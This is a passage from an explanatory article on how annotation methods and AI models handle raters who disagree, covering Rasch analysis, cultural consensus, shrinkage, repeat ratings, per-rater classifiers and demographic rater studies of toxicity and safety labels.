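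Agreement among the models gave little warning of any of this. On nine of the ten questions, the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their alpha on whether a comment calls for violence was 0.758 on the 70 comments, compared with 0.697 for people. Yet on the larger set, the response scale for that question did not work because its thresholds were out of order. Each threshold should be higher than the last, since "strongly agree" should require a more violent comment than "agree". When a threshold is lower than the one before it, the answer between them is not the most likely one for any comment, so it does not mark a real step on the scale. The models could agree on which comments were violent even though the five answers did not measure how violent they were.

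### Hard items and misread people

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used Rasch residuals to test whether people and model judges struggle with the same items. They used SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people, three of them experts, had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions (coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance). The researchers had 17 small language models do the same and fitted a separate Rasch model to each panel. For each summary and dimension, they averaged the absolute residuals across the members of each panel.

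The two panels' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37, but the sizes of their residuals had a correlation of only 0.15. When Cong and colleagues compared only the stronger judges, the three experts and the seven largest models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, while the one for residual size stayed low, at 0.09. By their measure, consistency was hard for the models to judge on 75 percent of summaries and for people on 51 percent. For coherence, the figures were 35 and 57 percent. Checking a summary against its source may be harder for small models, whereas people may disagree more about what makes a text coherent.

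Noise must account for part of the low correlation, because each human value averages only eight residuals and measurement error pulls any correlation towards zero. More importantly for misread raters, the measure shows which items are hard, not whom the models misread. It averages absolute residuals over the panel, which removes both the direction of each residual and the identity of the rater. If one rater consistently found the models too generous about coherence, her residuals would be averaged with seven other people's. Someone with the same data could instead keep the signs and group the residuals by rater.

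### One answer key or several

The Rasch model gives each comment one score, which assumes that the raters share a view of what is hateful. Cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed in the 1980s, can test that assumption. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) compares the task to working out an exam's answer key while grading the people who took it.

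The calculation in *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) starts from a table of how closely each pair of respondents agrees across all the questions. The table's eigenvalues measure how much of the agreement each independent pattern accounts for. If the largest is at least three times the second, researchers conventionally conclude that the group shares one answer key. The leading pattern also gives each person a "competence" score, and averaging everyone's answers, weighted by competence, gives the key. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that competence means closeness to the majority pattern, not better knowledge, so a misread rater would probably score low.

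The cut-off of three is only a rule of thumb. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) reports ratios of 2.76 and 2.62 for two quizzes on US state capitals, which have a single answer key. Guessing can lower the ratio even when people share the same outlook.

The opposite error matters more here. Suppose a pool has two equal camps, each in perfect internal agreement, and the correlation between the camps' answers is $r$. The ratio of the eigenvalues is then

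$$\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2} = \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

and it falls below 3 only when $r$ is below 0.5. Two camps of five that differ on 40 of 200 comments, as the tenth rater did from her nine colleagues, have a correlation of about 0.65 and a ratio of 4.8. With a single dissenter the ratio is about 17.

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) tested panels of four simulated personas for each of 20 countries on 310 either-or scenarios. Every panel passed, with median ratios above 20, although the personas in one panel split on almost a third of the scenarios. Passing the test means that one pattern dominates, but a minority can still have its own key for one subject. To detect this, researchers can repeat the test for each subject or use extensions of the theory that estimate several keys at once.

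### How much luck can explain

All of these estimates depend on how many items a person has rated. If an AI model's true match rate with a rater is $p$, the rate observed on $n$ items falls within

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

about 95 percent of the time. At a true rate of 80 percent, this is 17.5 points either way with 20 items and 5.5 points with 200. A rater who happens to match on 65 percent of 20 items may be no different from one who matches on 95 percent. If only ten of the items concern the subject of interest, the margin for that subject is about 25 points.

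Large pools make the problem worse. Among 1,000 identical raters, about 25 will fall below the lower limit by chance, and sorting the pool by match rate will put them at the bottom. If the 11,143 raters of the hate speech corpus each rated 26 comments and had the same true match rate, about 280 would fall below the limit by chance.

A stricter test reduces false alarms. The Bonferroni correction, one of the methods the Council of Europe chapter recommends, divides the accepted risk of error by the number of comparisons. For 1,000 raters with 200 items each, it lowers the limit from 74.5 to about 69 percent. But it would miss roughly five out of six raters whose true match rate is 72 percent.

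Shrinkage is a gentler remedy. A multilevel model, which estimates all the raters together, pulls each person's figure towards the average of the pool, and it pulls harder when the person has rated few items:

$$\hat{p}_j = \bar{p} + \lambda_j\,(p_j - \bar{p}) \qquad \lambda_j = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + s_j^2}$$

Here $p_j$ is the rater's observed match rate, $\bar{p}$ is the pool's average, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of true rates between raters, and $s_j^2$ is the sampling variance of $p_j$. Suppose true rates vary around 80 percent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and one rater's observed rate is 60 percent. With 20 items, $\lambda_j$ is about 0.24 and the estimate of the rater's true rate is 75 percent. With 200 items, $\lambda_j$ is about 0.76 and the estimate is 65 percent.

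On average, shrunken estimates are closer to the truth than raw ones, but their errors are larger for some raters than for others. A rater whose true match rate is 60 percent, and who has rated only 20 items, looks almost normal after shrinkage. Estimates for people from small groups are especially likely to be wrong if the model pulls them towards a majority that differs from them. A multilevel model can instead pull each rater towards the average of her own group, if the raters' groups are known and each group has enough people.

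Rasch analyses report a similar ratio called rater separation reliability, the share of the variation in severity that is not measurement error. It was 0.98 for the German examiners and 0.94 in the hate speech corpus, where each rater had answered about 260 questions. General severity is thus fairly easy to measure, but a shift on one subject is harder to measure because the estimate rests on a handful of comments.

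### Asking the same person twice

Repeat ratings are the most direct way to tell Ben from Chloe. The project shows each rater some items again after a delay and counts how often the answers match. Ben will often contradict himself, while Chloe will repeat her earlier answers about her religion.

Repeats also let us estimate the highest share of a rater's answers that any AI model could match. Suppose a rater has a settled view of every comment but gives the wrong yes/no answer with probability $s$. Two answers to the same comment will then differ with probability $2s(1-s)$. For the 25 percent inconsistency that Xu and Jurgens cite, $s$ is about 0.15, so even a model that predicted this rater's settled views perfectly would match only 85 percent of her answers. A model that matches 80 percent of her answers is wrong about her settled view on about 8 percent of the comments, whereas one that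 matches 80 percent for a rater who never contradicts herself is wrong on 20 percent.

Raters may remember their first answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are, so the two rounds need some time between them. If the gap is too long, though, a rater's severity can drift as the work goes on, and they may answer differently the second time without having been careless on either occasion. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) addresses this drift by estimating severity separately for each period, while using neighbouring periods to inform each estimate.

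## Models tested against individual raters in existing datasets

Researchers can look for misread raters in existing data if it records who gave each label. They hide some of the labels from a model, have it predict them, and compare the predictions with what each person answered. They can score the predictions against the majority label, against all the individual ratings pooled, or against one rater at a time. In the ten-rater example, these scores were 100 percent, 98 percent and, for the tenth rater, 80 percent. The best-known early studies reported the first two kinds of score.

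### Removing raters' inconsistency before scoring

Some of a model's apparent errors are due to slips by the rater. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, tried to remove the effect of these slips before scoring. They compared a classifier with each rater's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. For a yes/no question, the method has four steps.

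1. Measure how often raters contradict themselves. The Jigsaw toxicity data contains 100,696 repeat ratings, in which someone judged a comment they had judged before. Raters waver more on divisive comments, so Gordon and colleagues sorted the comments into 20 bands by their share of toxic votes. In the band from 55 to 60 percent, repeat answers differed 29.1 percent of the time.
2. Convert this into a flip rate $p$, the chance that a single answer departs from the rater's primary label. The earlier formula for repeat answers, $2p(1-p)$, gives a $p$ of 0.176 for this band.
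3. Correct the vote on each comment. If a share $v$ of the raters called it toxic, the estimated share whose primary label is "toxic" is

$$v^* = \frac{v - p}{1 - 2p}$$

   A comment with six toxic votes out of ten gets (0.6 − 0.176) / 0.648, or about 65 percent. Negative results count as zero.

4. Draw at least ten labels per comment at random in the corrected proportions, and score the classifier against all of them.

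Gordon and colleagues applied this to a toxicity classifier with a popular design from a public competition. They measured ROC AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one (guessing gives 0.5). The ROC AUC was 0.973 against the majority label but only 0.726 against the corrected individual labels. Even a model that always gave the majority label would have scored only 0.734 against those individual labels.

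That imaginary model gets a perfect score on any task by the usual method, but its score against individual raters depends on how much the raters disagree.

| Task | Measure | Score of a model that copies the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a comment is toxic | ROC AUC | 0.734 |
| Whether an article is credible | Accuracy | 62.6% |
| How adult a web page is | Accuracy | 79.5% |
| What a photo shows | Accuracy | 91.1% |
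| Which sense a word has in a sentence | Accuracy | 99.7% |

The more objective tasks lose much less, although the photos still lose nine points and the credibility figure comes from only 50 articles.

On toxicity, the majority-copying model's misses were mostly too lenient. Its precision was 0.774, so raters agreed with 77 percent of its "toxic" verdicts. Its recall was 0.494, so it caught just under half of the raters' own "toxic" labels. Together these figures imply about 3.5 "toxic" labels that the model missed (residual +1) for every "toxic" verdict that a rater rejected (residual −1). When three raters in ten find a comment toxic, the majority label is "not toxic" and the model is too lenient for all three.

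The method cannot identify those raters, because it corrects the votes on each comment and then discards the names. It also applies the same correction whether a dissenter is consistent or careless. Suppose one rater in ten calls a comment toxic and the flip rate is 5 percent. The formula cuts the dissenting share from 10 to 5.6 percent. At a flip rate of 10 percent, it would reduce that share to zero, even if the dissenter never changes her mind.

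The problem is worse for datasets without repeat ratings, including the credibility, photo and word-sense data. For these, Gordon and colleagues used a recommender-system technique that predicts each person's labels from those of similar people, and they counted its wrong predictions as flips. They warn that it handles outliers badly when no group shares their stable views, so it would treat the tenth rater's settled opinions as mistakes.

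They could partly check the correction on 2,662 cases in which a Jigsaw rater had judged the same comment at least three times. When they treated each rater's most common answer as the truth, the correction brought measured accuracy 27 percent closer to the right value and ROC AUC 36 percent closer. This improved on the raw votes, but most of the error remained.

### A separate prediction for each rater

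A model that gives one answer per post cannot match every rater when raters disagree. The model in *Dealing with Disagreements* instead gives one answer per rater. It uses a single language model, BERT, to convert each post into numbers, and has a small output layer, or head, for each rater, trained on that person's labels. The researchers tested it on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labelled for hate speech.

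They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into one score out of 100. A conventional model trained on majority labels scored 57.3 against the majority vote. The separate heads' combined vote on each post scored 59.5, so modeling the raters separately did not lower the score. Against the raters' individual labels, the heads scored 63.2. The researchers did not score the conventional model on individual labels, so we don't know how much the heads improved on it. The 63.2 also pools all the ratings, which gives the most weight to the raters who labeled the most posts.

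A model with a separate head for each rater needs enough examples from each one to learn from. In an emotion dataset with 82 raters, some heads had no positive examples, and the multi-head model beat the conventional one on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels each, it beat the conventional model on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped.

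A model can work around the shortage by predicting the views of a group. The model in *When the Majority is Wrong* predicts how members of the group that a statement targets would rate it. This recovers information that a majority vote discards when the group is a small part of the pool. It would help the tenth rater if others in her community shared her view and the project had data on who belonged to it, but it would still misread someone who disagrees with her own group.

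In *Venire*, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024) present a system that learns from a Reddit moderation team's logs how each moderator tends to decide, and recommends a panel vote when it predicts the team will split. In a simulation on toxicity data, sending a third of the cases to a panel gave nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. On a smaller dataset, in which crowd workers applied a real rule from the forum r/ChangeMyView, reaching that level took 60 percent of the cases. These results don't establish that the system predicts each moderator correctly, because it can send the right cases to a panel without identifying which moderators will dissent.

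### Grouping raters who agree

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) group raters by their labels alone. They calculate kappa for each pair of raters on the items both have labelled (or a similar measure when an item can have several labels), then cluster raters who tend to agree, usually into three groups. They take a majority vote within each cluster and train a model to predict the clusters' labels. In a set of Nigerian Pidgin posts labelled for sentiment, eleven raters formed clusters of three, three and five. One rater had contributed 7,982 labels and another only 676, so clustering gave the model more examples for learning the less active rater's views than that rater's labels alone could provide.

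Belay and colleagues used 40 datasets in 18 languages, though only 15 of these had enough raters for clustering to make a difference. On the Pidgin posts, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) rose from 23.5 for a model trained on majority labels to 71.8 for the best clustered version.

A weak baseline probably accounts for much of that gain. About 55 percent of the Pidgin posts are negative, and a program that called every post negative would have a macro-F1 of about 24. In Mozambican Portuguese, 66 percent of the posts are neutral, and a program that always answered "neutral" would get 26.5, exactly the baseline's score. For both languages, the baseline seems to have learned little more than the most common label.

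Belay and colleagues combined the clusters' predictions into one answer and scored it against the overall majority vote. Their results show that clustering can help a model predict the majority, but not that it helps anyone in a minority. The majority within each cluster can also outvote the cluster's other members. With only three clusters, a person with unusual views may be grouped with people who still disagree with her, though less than people in the other clusters do.

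### What the majority vote removed from HateXplain

In HateXplain, three raters labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* that the raters disagreed on 48.7 percent of the training posts. A two-to-one vote discards one label in three, so the majority vote discarded roughly one label in six across the training set.

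Raters disagreed most often on posts with the majority label "offensive", splitting on 67.9 percent of them, compared with 50.5 percent for "hate speech" and 35.5 percent for "normal". In the test data, 405 of the 950 split posts (42.6 percent) divided raters only between "hate speech" and "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues call this a concentration of disagreement at the boundary between the two, but it is modest, since an even spread across the three possible pairs of labels would put about a third of the splits there.

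The raters had also highlighted the words that justified their labels, which provides an unusual check on whether they were paying attention. For posts that split raters between "hate speech" and "offensive", Muhumuza and colleagues measured the overlap between each pair of raters' highlights by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Some pairs marked exactly the same words but chose different labels.

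This is good evidence that careless reading isn't the main cause. The researchers conclude that raters have different thresholds for hate speech, which in Rasch terms is a difference in severity. Many of the outvoted people may therefore be more like Ana, who is strict, than Chloe, who is misread. The dataset has no information about raters' backgrounds, but it identifies who gave each label, so someone could estimate each rater's severity and see how much disagreement remains after accounting for it.

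Muhumuza and colleagues then trained three BERT models. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate head for each of 106 raters, and the researchers averaged the heads' outputs.

| What the model learned from | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split posts | Average confidence when wrong on hate/offensive splits |
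|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71% |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 65% |
| Individual raters | 82.6% | 54.5% | 50% |

Overall accuracy was about 69 percent for all three, which hides the drop of 22 to 28 points. The model trained on majority labels also had fairly high confidence when it was wrong, so its confidence did little to help users spot errors.

The researchers read the last row as a failure of separate heads. But the accuracy figures compare every model with the majority label, so on a split post, a model that predicts the dissenter's label is marked wrong. A randomly chosen one of the three raters would match a two-to-one majority only 67 percent of the time, so some of the drop comes from this scoring method. Averaging the heads also combines their separate predictions into one answer, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. A fair test would compare each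 head's predictions with its own rater's labels.

### Whom personalised models predict badly

Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, made that comparison on the largest scale so far. They assembled 46 English datasets on subjects including hate speech, politeness, humour and emotion, and ran 15 algorithms on each. These included models with separate heads for raters, methods from recommender systems, a general-purpose model that fills in tables, and simple averages. Each algorithm learned from 95 percent of the ratings and predicted the other 5 percent, rater by rater.

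The researchers wanted to know whether the algorithms made larger errors for people who disagree with others, and for people who had labelled little. They fitted one regression to all the results:

$$Y_{mda} = \alpha_{md} + \beta_D D_{da} + \beta_S S_{da} + \gamma T_{da} + \varepsilon_{mda}$$

- $Y_{mda}$ is algorithm $m$'s average squared error on rater $a$ in dataset $d$, divided by the square of the scale's range. A perfect prediction gives 0 and the worst possible one gives 1.
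- $\alpha_{md}$ is a separate starting level for each pairing of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares raters only with others in the same dataset.
- $D_{da}$ is the rater's disagreement. For each text, it takes the share of the other raters who gave a different rating, and then averages over texts.
- $S_{da}$ is sparsity, the share of texts that the rater did not label.
- $T_{da}$ is the logarithm of one plus the rater's number of test ratings. It is a control, because the way the researchers split the data links how much a rater has in the test set to how much the algorithms could learn from.
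- $\varepsilon_{mda}$ is whatever the other terms leave unexplained.

The disagreement, sparsity and control terms are in standard deviations from the dataset's average, and raters with more test ratings count for more.

The coefficient for disagreement, $\beta_D$, was 0.025, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.033. When labels and predictions are both yes/no, squared error is the share of predictions that miss. A rater two standard deviations above average in disagreement would therefore have a match rate about 5 percentage points below the average rater's. On a five-point scale, each standard deviation of disagreement adds 0.4 to the squared error, which would increase a typical miss of 1 point to about 1.2 points.

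The coefficient for sparsity, $\beta_S$, was 0.001, with an interval from −0.001 to 0.003, so people who had labelled few items were not detectably harder to predict.

### How much of the result is built in

An algorithm that predicts near the average must do worse on people who are far from it. Suppose one rater in ten calls a comment toxic, and an algorithm predicts the average, 0.1. Its squared error is 0.01 for each of the other nine and 0.81 for the dissenter. Her error is larger because the algorithm was designed to predict the average rating, not hers.

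In the ten-rater example, the tenth rater's disagreement is 3.3 standard deviations above that of the other nine, and a model that copies the majority has an error of 0.20 on her and zero on them. That gives a coefficient of 0.06, more than twice what Lowmanstone and colleagues found. Copying the majority is therefore enough to explain a positive coefficient.

Three of the 15 algorithms predict only averages. Lowmanstone and colleagues repeated the regression six times, each time leaving out one family of algorithms. The link with disagreement held without the averages too, so they alone don't produce it. It also held when the researchers repeatedly resampled the sources of the datasets.

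But the other algorithms' predictions can also be pulled towards the average. When a person has rated only a few texts, the safest prediction relies heavily on everyone else's ratings, just as shrinkage does with match rates. Careless raters also add to the link, because someone who clicks at random disagrees with others a lot and no algorithm can predict their ratings. A few such raters could make the coefficient positive even if the algorithms predicted every sincere dissenter perfectly.

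The measure of disagreement has weaknesses that could affect the estimate in either direction. In 15 of the 46 datasets, texts have fewer than two ratings on average, so a rater's score often depends on a single other person's answer. This adds random error, which usually makes a real link look weaker. The score also ignores the size of a disagreement, so on a scale from 0 to 100, ratings of 60 and 61 count the same as ratings of 0 and 100.

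A better test would calculate the coefficient for each algorithm and compare it with the coefficient for the plain average of each text's ratings. If an algorithm that predicts individuals had a much smaller coefficient than the plain average, it would be recovering some of the dissenters' views. If the two were similar, its predictions would not be personalised in practice. Repeat ratings could then show how much of the remaining error comes from the raters' own inconsistency.

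The result still matters because most of these algorithms are designed to predict individuals, yet they have not removed the disadvantage dissenters face, whatever its causes. But squared error doesn't show whether a prediction was too high or too low, so the regression cannot show which of these dissenters are misread.

The regression found no effect of sparsity, which is harder to interpret. It estimates a single effect for all raters, but extra labels should help most with raters who differ from the crowd, since an algorithm can predict a typical rater from other people's answers. Adding a term that multiplies disagreement by sparsity would test this. Until someone runs that test, the finding is only weak evidence that an algorithm can predict dissenters who have labelled few texts.

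Lowmanstone and colleagues suggest that dataset creators who want good predictions might focus on guidelines that increase agreement. Such guidelines could lower the measured error simply by giving raters less room to express different views. They note that their study is correlational and did not test such a change.

### What stored labels leave open

After a project ends, the dataset usually contains an anonymous number for each rater and a list of their labels. Suppose a model's predictions for rater 112 are consistently more lenient than her labels on comments about religion. The residuals would be the same whether she holds a considered view or misunderstood one line of the instructions and applied that misreading to every comment.

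Repeat ratings like those in the Jigsaw data can show that a rater's answers are stable, but she may be repeating the same misunderstanding. The highlighted words in HateXplain suggest that its raters read the posts, but not that they gave their honest opinion. A rater who fears losing paid work for disagreeing too often may choose the answer she expects from others. Her labels would then match the majority's, and her residuals would not show that the model misreads what she actually thinks.

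A re-analysis also can't recover the views of raters whom a project removed, and the Measuring Hate Speech team removed poorly fitting raters. Finding out what dissenters meant requires recruiting raters, recording something about who they are, and asking them to explain their answers.

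## Studies that recruit raters from different groups

Existing datasets rarely have enough members of a group rating the same items to show whether those members agree with each other. Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the groups in advance, hiring enough people from each and giving everyone the same items. They can then compare agreement within each group with agreement between groups.

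### Three pools, one set of comments

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) used three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, an archive of comments on news articles, giving 382,500 annotations. The researchers had chosen two-thirds of the comments for mentioning African American or LGBTQ people.

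On average, the pools barely differed. The odds of a more toxic rating from the control pool were 0.96 times those from the LGBTQ pool. If LGBTQ raters called half of a set of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 49 percent toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly. The gap was wider for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool, but few comments contain threats.

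Some comments divided the pools completely. One commenter remarked that a news story had left out that the killer was Black and the victims were white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter predicted sarcastically that people would call a gunman mentally ill, not a terrorist, because he was white. All five control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. If a model's ratings matched the control pool's, African American raters would find it too lenient on the first comment and too harsh on the second, and the two residuals would cancel when averaged.

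These comments are among the most extreme in the dataset. The average ratings of the African American and control pools differed by at least one point, on a four-point scale, for 12.4 percent of comments. Chance would produce some gaps this large even between two panels from the same pool. If individual ratings of a contested comment have a standard deviation of one point, two random panels of five will differ by at least a point on more than a tenth of such comments. Goyal and colleagues found that 71 percent of the high-disagreement comments mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools' averages matched exactly. But two-thirds of the sample was chosen for such mentions, so 71 percent is probably not much above the overall rate.

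The researchers then trained a toxicity classifier on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, the LGBTQ pool's classifier had the highest ROC AUC, at 0.79, followed by the control pool's at 0.75 and the African American pool's at 0.71. The order was reversed on Civil Comments test data, with 0.87 for the LGBTQ pool's classifier, 0.90 for the control pool's and 0.91 for the African American pool's. These scores depend on other people's labels, so they don't show how well each classifier predicts the three pools' ratings. Measuring that would require testing each classifier on each pool's ratings of comments outside the classifier's training data.

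### Agreement within a group and across its border

DICES, a dataset of safety ratings that researchers now also use to test model judges, has far more raters per item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in twelve combinations of age group and ethnicity. All of them rated the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each rater answered 16 questions about a conversation, and a single "yes" counted as that rater judging it unsafe. After the researchers removed 19 people for low-quality work, 104 remained.

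An in-house safety expert had also labelled every conversation, and the expert's label differed from that of the majority of raters on 34 percent of them. In 30 percent of all conversations, the expert chose unsafe and the majority chose safe, while the reverse happened in only 4 percent. A model that copied the expert perfectly would therefore contradict the majority on about 119 conversations, and on about 105 of them it would be too strict by the majority's standard.

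Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, developed a way to test whether a group has a shared view of its own. They divide the agreement among a group's members by the members' agreement with everyone else:

$$\text{group association index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement with people outside it}}$$

Both quantities can be versions of Krippendorff's alpha. An index of 1 means that group members agree with each other as much as with outsiders. To test whether a higher or lower value could be due to chance, the researchers shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculate the index each time. They keep each person's ratings together to account for how one person's answers tend to resemble each other.

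| Group in DICES | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |
| All white raters | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |

Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. White raters as a whole had an index close to 1, which hid opposite patterns among men and women. White men chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one for all raters. White women agreed with raters outside their group more than with each other, so a single "white" category describes them poorly.

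These results are tentative because the groups are so small. Only one index in the table, that of the nine white men, remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Even the most cohesive groups have an alpha below 0.25, so their members disagree with one another a great deal.

The index can also be high when agreement of any kind is low. Prabhakaran and colleagues applied it to D3, a dataset in which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated social media comments for offensiveness. Raters over 50 from China and culturally related countries had an index of 2.2, the highest of all. Their agreement with each other was only 0.137, but their agreement with everyone else was lower still, at 0.061.

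### Guessing what offends the other side

A project that can't recruit a group might ask other people to guess its members' judgements. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues tested how well this works for American political groups in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023). They collected 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned guns and 600 that mentioned abortion. Raters said whether each comment offended them and whether it would offend people of the other political identities.

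In a pilot without quotas, 66 percent of the 117 raters were Democrats, 23 percent Republicans and 11 percent independents. Three raters drawn at random from such a pool would include no Republican 46 percent of the time. In the main study, the researchers required at least six raters of each political identity for every batch of comments.

Democrats and independents agreed most about what offended them, but even their kappa was only 0.43. The choice of comments probably lowered it, since nine automatic classifiers had split almost evenly on a third of each batch. Republicans were the worst at predicting what would offend others. For example, they expected independents to be offended by a comment calling for Donald Trump to be imprisoned over the Capitol attack, but independents were not. The researchers conclude that neither people nor language models could reliably predict offence across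 political lines. Asking either to guess what offends a group is therefore a poor substitute for recruiting its members.

### Training on one group's ratings

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained on the ratings of different groups. The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety training, so some were abusive. Each person rated five answers on toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. About three people rated each answer.

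The researchers describe men as rating the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. That figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, so the gap in the share of raters is smaller than 18 percent suggests. If half of the women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45 percent of the men would. By the same calculation, if half of the white raters considered an answer emotionally aware, about 59 percent of Black raters would, and if half of the liberals did, about 56 percent of conservatives would. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five dimensions.

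These gaps are modest, but chance is unlikely to explain most of them. Seven of the analysis's 70 demographic comparisons have a p-value of 0.01 or less, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Agreement within each group was also low, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity. Men and women both had an alpha of 0.38, so comparing alphas would not have revealed that men were more lenient.

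Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned separate copies of seven small language models, each on one group's ratings, so that each copy would favour the kinds of answer that group had rated more highly. They used GPT-4o-mini to score the results from 0 to 1.

| Groups whose ratings trained the models | Quality scored | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Women rather than men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
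| Liberals rather than conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White rather than Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences are statistically significant, so the choice of raters affected the models' behaviour, but how the researchers combined the ratings had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the original models, while training on the majority label lowered it by 0.158.

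GPT-4o-mini scored every model, so the higher scores for models trained on white or liberal raters' feedback may mean only that those raters' idea of emotional awareness is closer to GPT-4o-mini's, not that their feedback is better. Two human experts checked 50 of the responses and agreed with the automatic scores about 85 percent of the time, but two people cannot represent all the groups. To find out whether a model trained on Black raters' feedback serves Black users better, the researchers would need to ask Black raters to judge its answers.

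### When people choose the conversation

In these studies the researchers chose what people rated. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues instead invited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with language models about subjects they chose themselves. The 8,011 conversations took place in late 2023 and involved 21 models. Each person's opening message went to up to four models at once, and the person scored each reply on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect".

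The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Mistral 7B was seven places higher among participants from Africa than in the overall ranking, and Llama 2 7B was seven places lower among those from Asia. Some of this may be noise, because random samples of 100 people also produced quite different orders among the top ten. Participants also asked the models about different things, so a regional difference could reflect their questions rather than how they judged the answers. However, in some cases several people asked practically the same question, such as whether God exists, and still preferred different answers.

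PRISM also shows how an average can hide a worse result for a minority. In a simulation with the American participants, Kirk and colleagues drew panels of 100 people, let each panel pick its favourite model, and checked how the rest of the population had rated that model. All-white panels picked models that suited the population slightly better on average than those picked by representative panels, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels. But non-white participants were worse off with the all-white panels' choices.

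No model suited everyone. Even the most popular one was the favourite only 45 percent of the time when shown with three others, compared with 25 percent by chance.

### How well a group predicts its members

The evidence so far suggests that groups can differ in ways that a pooled figure hides. In another line of research, researchers have usually found that knowing a person's group does little to help predict that person's ratings.

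Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, added layers for sociodemographic groups to models that predict each rater's toxicity labels, but the predictions did not improve significantly. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of its members. For example, women's average rating of a comment may be a poor guide to how a particular woman will rate it.

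Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, compared several kinds of information about raters. In the dataset they used, each person had rated 20 comments from 0 to 4 and answered survey questions, such as which online forums they used and whether they considered toxic content a problem. The table shows the average size of the error for the most accurate method, which used text representations from OpenAI, and for the language model Mistral.

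| Information about the rater | Error, best method | Error, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the comment | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Demographics | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Earlier ratings | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Earlier ratings and survey answers | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Earlier ratings, survey answers and demographics | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Demographics alone reduced the best method's error by about 5 percent, and a person's earlier ratings reduced it by 12 percent. When the models already had the earlier ratings and survey answers, adding demographics lowered the best method's error by another 0.08, but lowered the error for Mistral and the other two models tested by only 0.01.

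The larger gain may not be reliable. Adding survey answers to earlier ratings made the best method's predictions worse, which useful information shouldn't do. Its error fell from 0.69 to 0.66 when the researchers added demographics that another program had guessed from the same ratings and survey answers, even though the guesses contain no new information. Differences of a few hundredths therefore reflect how the method handles its inputs more than the value of demographics.

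### Why both findings can be true

Consider two equally large groups of raters. People in group A flag 40 percent of comments as toxic on average and people in group B flag 50 percent. Within each group, individual rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The share of all the variation between people that lies between the groups is

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 15^2} = 0.10$$

because each group's average is 5 points from the overall average of 45 percent. The other 90 percent of the variation is among people in the same group.

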